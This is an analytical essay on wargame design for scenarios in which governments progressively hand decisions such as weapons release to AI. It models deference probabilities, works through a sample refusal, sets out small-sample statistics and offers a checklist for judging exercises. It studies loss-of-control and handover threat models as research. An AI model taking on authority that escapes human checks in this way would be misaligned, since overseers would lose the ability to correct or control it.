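A decision must rise three times to get from level 1 to level 4. Each rise takes 1/*p* turns on average, so all three take 3/*p*. With *p* at 0.3, that is ten turns, or two and a half years.

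To get there within four turns, the player has to accept at least three times. The chance of accepting all four times is *p*⁴. The chance of accepting exactly three times is 4*p*³(1 − *p*), because the one refusal can come in any of the four turns. With *p* at 0.3, the total is

4 × 0.027 × 0.7 + 0.0081 = 0.0837

If the six decisions move independently, the chance that at least one of them reaches level 4 is

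1 − (1 − 0.0837)⁶ ≈ 0.41

| *p* | Mean time to level 4 | A given decision gets there within four turns | At least one of the six does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 years | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 years | 8% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 15 months | 48% | 98% |

Tripling *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the mean time to a third, but it makes a given decision about 23 times as likely to reach level 4 within the year. This is because three acceptances are needed, so the probability rises roughly with the cube of *p*. By comparison, doubling the number of decisions to twelve at the lowest rate raises the last figure only from 2% to 4%. If two designers agree about the AI, the country and the rules, but not about *p*, full handover could almost never happen in one designer's exercise and almost always happen in the other's.

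The game's length matters nearly as much. With *p* at 0.3 and eight turns, a single decision has a 45% chance of reaching level 4, and there is a 97% chance that at least one decision does. These odds are almost the same as in a four-turn game with *p* at 0.6.

The only measured rates for choosing *p* come from programmers. Anthropic's comparison of new and heavy users of Claude Code implies that at least 16% of the remaining supervised use switched to automatic approval every three months. About half of users had granted standing permission to run commands, and that share was growing by a point a week, which implies a three-month rate of about 26%. A *p* of 0.3 would therefore mean that officials give up control of weapons release slightly faster than programmers stopped checking code, and a *p* of 0.6 would mean they do so more than twice as fast. Either could be right in a war, but a designer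 who uses either should say that it is a guess.

### Decisions that move together

Rolling six separate dice is a poor way to model a government in a crisis. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) refers to a list of seven critical domains in which a government might hand over power to deal with a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars other than those between great powers could lead governments to deploy AI they can't adequately control. It calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses, because there is little direct evidence for it. If it is right, one war could raise the levels for intelligence assessment, military planning and weapons release in the same turn.

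Suppose each turn has a one-in-four chance of a crisis. Players accept with probability 0.75 in a crisis and 0.15 otherwise, so the average probability is still 0.3. At the extreme, the facilitator could roll one die for all six decisions, so that they always have the same result.

| How the decisions move, with *p* averaging 0.3 | At least one reaches level 4 in four turns | At least three do | All six do |
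|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 1% | One in three million |
| With shared crises | 32% | 5% | 0.1% |
| As a block | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Shared crises make it less likely that *any* decision reaches level 4 but far more likely that most or all of them do. If a report gave only the number of games in which the AI gained full control of something, shared crises would appear to make a country safer. But the other five departments might help if only procurement lost control, whereas no department could help if all six did.

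### Reversals and unequal rates

So far authority has only gone up. In the next version, a decision at level 2 or 3 can also fall by one level, with a probability of 0.3 each turn, the same as its chance of rising. The first rise still takes 3.3 turns on average, but the second takes 6.7 and the third takes 10, because players have to repeat any rise they have undone. The mean time to level 4 doubles, from two and a half years to five.

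In a four-turn game, the ability to take authority back makes almost no difference. It lowers the chance that a given decision reaches level 4 only from 8% to 7%, because a decision that falls back even once needs at least five turns to get there. A short exercise will therefore make this ability look nearly worthless. In a very long game, falling back only delays a decision, which eventually reaches level 4 because that is the only level it can't leave.

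The rates needn't be equal either. Let *p* be 0.6 for laboratory research, 0.4 for security monitoring, 0.3 each for procurement and intelligence assessment, and 0.1 each for military planning and weapons release. The average is again 0.3, but the chance that at least one decision reaches level 4 within the year rises from 41% to 64%. Laboratory research accounts for most of that, with a 48% chance by itself. For weapons release, the chance falls from 8% to 0.4%. "The AI took full control in two games out of three" would be a fair summary of the dice rolls, but readers would probably think it meant control of weapons.

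Even this version treats the decisions as too separate. Once the AI writes the intelligence assessments with little review, the player in charge of weapons relies on them to understand the situation and might accept more readily. A designer could allow for this by raising *p* for weapons release from 0.1 to 0.3 when intelligence assessment reaches level 3.

### A refusal and its price

Now people replace the dice. Before the game, the facilitator announces the penalty for each choice in military planning. A team that accepts a rise loses one of its ten readiness points to retraining. A team that refuses loses nothing unless the rival country attacks that turn, which happens if a four-sided die shows a one. It then loses three points because it responds more slowly. A team that refuses loses an average of 0.75 of a point, slightly less than if it accepts, so the penalties don't strongly favor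 either choice.

By the third turn, military planning is at level 2, where the AI writes the plans and the staff approve them. The AI's player says the rival is moving fuel towards the border, and so recommends level 3, where a plan takes effect after 12 hours unless the staff object. The player in charge of planning asks where the fuel estimate came from and learns that the same AI wrote it. New satellite pictures won't arrive until the next turn. The planning player refuses the move to level 3 and writes "I have no second source" on the decision card.

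The die shows a one. The rival shells a border depot while the staff are still reading the AI's proposed response, and the team drops from nine points to six. In the fourth turn, the player in charge of security monitoring accepts a rise after refusing every earlier one. The reason on that player's card is "we can't be late again".

After the game, the facilitator reveals that the AI was honest throughout and the fuel estimate was correct. The refusal shouldn't count as a mistake, even though it may now look like one, because the planner's reason was equally good whether or not the AI was lying. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2024) argues that the insights from a game are valid if players' decisions faithfully reflect how they understood the situation, whether or not those decisions succeed. Success is an especially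 poor measure of a decision when dice partly determine the outcome.

Ellison and Shepherd also want rules fixed in advance and known to the players. If the facilitator had thought of the attack only after hearing the refusal, the planner would have been punished for disobeying the AI, and everyone at the table would have learned from the punishment.

They still learned that one roll of a die could change another player's willingness to defer, because the security player's acceptance was a reaction to the attack. Three times out of four, the planner's refusal would have done no harm, and security monitoring might have stayed at level 1.

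Rubel describes a board game at the US Naval War College in which a small fleet badly beat a larger one after a string of very lucky rolls. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a player complained. Five such rolls in a row have a probability of about three in ten thousand. Over a thousand games, the result would be an obvious oddity, but most war games are played only once, so there are no other results to compare it with.

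### How much a few runs can tell

Six players each respond to four recommendations, so a single run of this exercise produces 24 answers but only one ending. Suppose the players accept seven of the 24, or 29%. Even if the answers were independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The chance that a given decision reaches level 4 within the year would then be somewhere between 1% and 30%, so one run can't show whether a country hands over control rarely or often.

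Some outcomes never occur in any run. In that case, the 95% upper bound is the highest rate at which a clean record would still turn up one time in 20. If the rate is *x* and there have been *n* runs, then (1 − *x*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the outcome | 95% upper bound on its rate | An exercise with about that many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | RAND's Robot Insurgency |
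| 25 | 11% | The games that informed *AI 2027* |
| 43 | 7% | Intelligence Rising |

The figure of about 25 comes from Kokotajlo and colleagues. Surgeons use a quicker version of the formula. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends dividing three by the number of patients when there are more than 30. For 43 games this also gives 7%, but for four games it gives 75%, so small series need the full formula.

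In Intelligence Rising, no company team ever held back the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. By this calculation, similar teams playing under the same rules might still do so in about one game in 14.

An upper bound is a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper bound chosen out of caution can make later calculations less cautious. Suppose that in four runs every group gives the AI control of weapons release. An analyst who sets the chance of refusal at its upper bound of 53% puts the chance of handover at 47%, making handover less likely than not even though it happened in every run.

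The paper recommends starting from what one already believes and then updating it. Someone who at first considers every refusal rate equally likely would expect refusal about one time in six after those four runs. But four runs shouldn't persuade someone who had good reasons for a different view. A person who starts at 50%, as confident as if that estimate rested on 20 earlier cases, would move only to 42%.

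These formulas also assume that the runs are independent, which they aren't if similar people play each time. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up across war games. The same senior experts tended to be invited to successive games and made much the same comments at each, so their opinions gained artificial weight.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If any two runs resemble each other with a correlation of *c*, then *n* runs are worth about

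n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of just 0.1, 25 runs are worth about seven and 43 are worth about eight. The upper bounds rise from 11% and 7% to 33% and 30%. However many games the organisers add, the total never exceeds the equivalent of ten. Inviting a few groups of hospital managers or judges would teach them more than another 20 evenings with AI researchers.

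Small changes between runs are another problem. RAND adjusted its scenario as it went along, so its four runs weren't quite the same exercise. Smith and colleagues sensibly put off looking for trends until they have enough runs.

### What wargames can establish

RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) argues that a wargame can't prove a theory, because too many things vary at once and nobody knows how well the results carry over to reality. It says building one is still useful, because the designer has to turn an abstract theory into roles, turns and rules. In the exercise above, anyone who believes that governments will defer under pressure has to decide who accepts each rise, how often they are asked and what they lose by refusing.

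Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, agree that a game played once shows only "a" potential future. They recommend treating games as experiments, with many runs, players assigned at random, and only one feature changed between two sets of runs. They helped build SIGNAL, a game that lets researchers control which weapons each player has. Its results gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. A designer could test the effect of the penalty for refusing a handover in the same way, by having ten groups play with the full penalty and ten with half.

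Rubel is warier of counting outcomes across games. In his example, two games end with several ships of one type sunk, which seems to reveal a weakness in the ship. But in one of the games, the umpires sank them on purpose to see how the players would report the losses. A reader who counts AI exercises that end in handover can make the same mistake if facilitators stipulated the handover in some of them.

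But Rubel makes an exception for anything that actually happens during a game rather than being simulated. In a game about military command, the ships are imaginary, but the players really send each other messages and wait for replies, so researchers can treat those exchanges as experimental data. Players' deference to a working AI assistant seems to qualify too. Because the players still face no real consequences, their behavior is better evidence of *how* people stop checking the assistant than of how often a real cabinet would.

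Comparisons between runs get harder as a game goes on. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tested AI judges on an exercise with seven roles and six turns, and logged 882 rulings over 21 runs. In most of the runs, the players followed a script so that they couldn't react to the rulings. Once players do react, a different outcome in the fifth turn could come from the judge's ruling in that turn or from anything the judge set in motion earlier. In the handover exercise, only the first turn is identical for every group. With 20 groups of six, that turn gives 120 answers to the same question, which can be compared directly. Later turns are better read as a history of each group's game.

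Some evidence suggests that role-play can forecast decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices predicted decisions in conflicts badly when they only imagined being on the other side. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the real decisions. This is a good reason to let people play ministers instead of asking them what ministers would do. But the researchers could check those forecasts against real conflicts between people, and there is no such record for a government with a superhuman adviser. Avin and colleagues also found that outcomes in their early games depended heavily on the facilitator's worldview. They asked players afterwards to record any rulings they disagreed with.

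Games can also uncover reasons that nobody had thought of. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a forum post, quotes a war college teacher whose students played the war between Athens and Sparta. Four of the five Athenian teams attacked Syracuse, although they all knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. Each explained that Persia was threatening the city's wheat supply from the Black Sea and that there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse. This result is little evidence of how often states make such attacks, but the players' explanation makes a famous blunder easier to understand. A handover exercise could similarly help explain why an official would give an AI control of weapons.

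### A checklist for someone else's exercise

Organisers can have a stake in an exercise's result. PolicyEd notes that organisations have changed the rules of wargames to influence the outcome, and leaked results that helped their cause. Readers should therefore check the rules of an exercise before considering its outcome.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the organisers list their premises? | They state what the AI can do, who may overrule it, when the story starts and how long it lasts | Only the AI's abilities appear |
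| Did players choose to defer? | The report separates their choices from what the facilitator announced | "The government handed over control", with no word on who decided |
| Where did the rates come from? | Each one has a source or the label "guess" | One rate for office supplies and missiles |
| Could players refuse, or take authority back? | Both were possible, at prices announced beforehand | Every refusal led to defeat |
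| What happened in runs with low deference? | They appear alongside the others, however dull | Only the dramatic runs appear |
| How many runs were there, and who played? | Counts for each outcome, and some players from outside the field | "Sometimes" and "often" |
| Do the organisers present the outcomes as forecasts? | They say what would follow if the premises held | The exercise "shows" what governments will do |

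Uneventful runs are the easiest to leave out of a write-up. Suppose the designer rolls dice for ten games at each of the three rates, with the decisions moving independently, and writes up only the games in which the AI gained full control of something. That would be about 14 games, ten of them from the highest rate. The record would include almost no games from the lowest rate, though nobody has shown that it is the least realistic.

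Sponsors can also overlook a result because they dislike it. Rubel describes the game that Japanese naval staff played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The umpires refloated a carrier that a freak die roll had sunk, which Rubel thinks was justified. But somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was raiding the island, and the staff seem to have ignored the question, which would have wrecked their plan if they had taken it seriously.

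The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page reports more than 30 runs of the group's exercise and says that governments are "sometimes" asleep at the wheel and cede power to the leading company, but it doesn't say how many runs ended this way. "Sometimes" could mean 2 runs out of 30 or 20 out of 30, which would suggest very different values of *p*.

News reports often present an exercise's outcome as a forecast. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, the Intelligence Rising project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The games showed that players find it hard to escape a race when the rules favour racing, but they can't validate the assumption that the real world works the same way.
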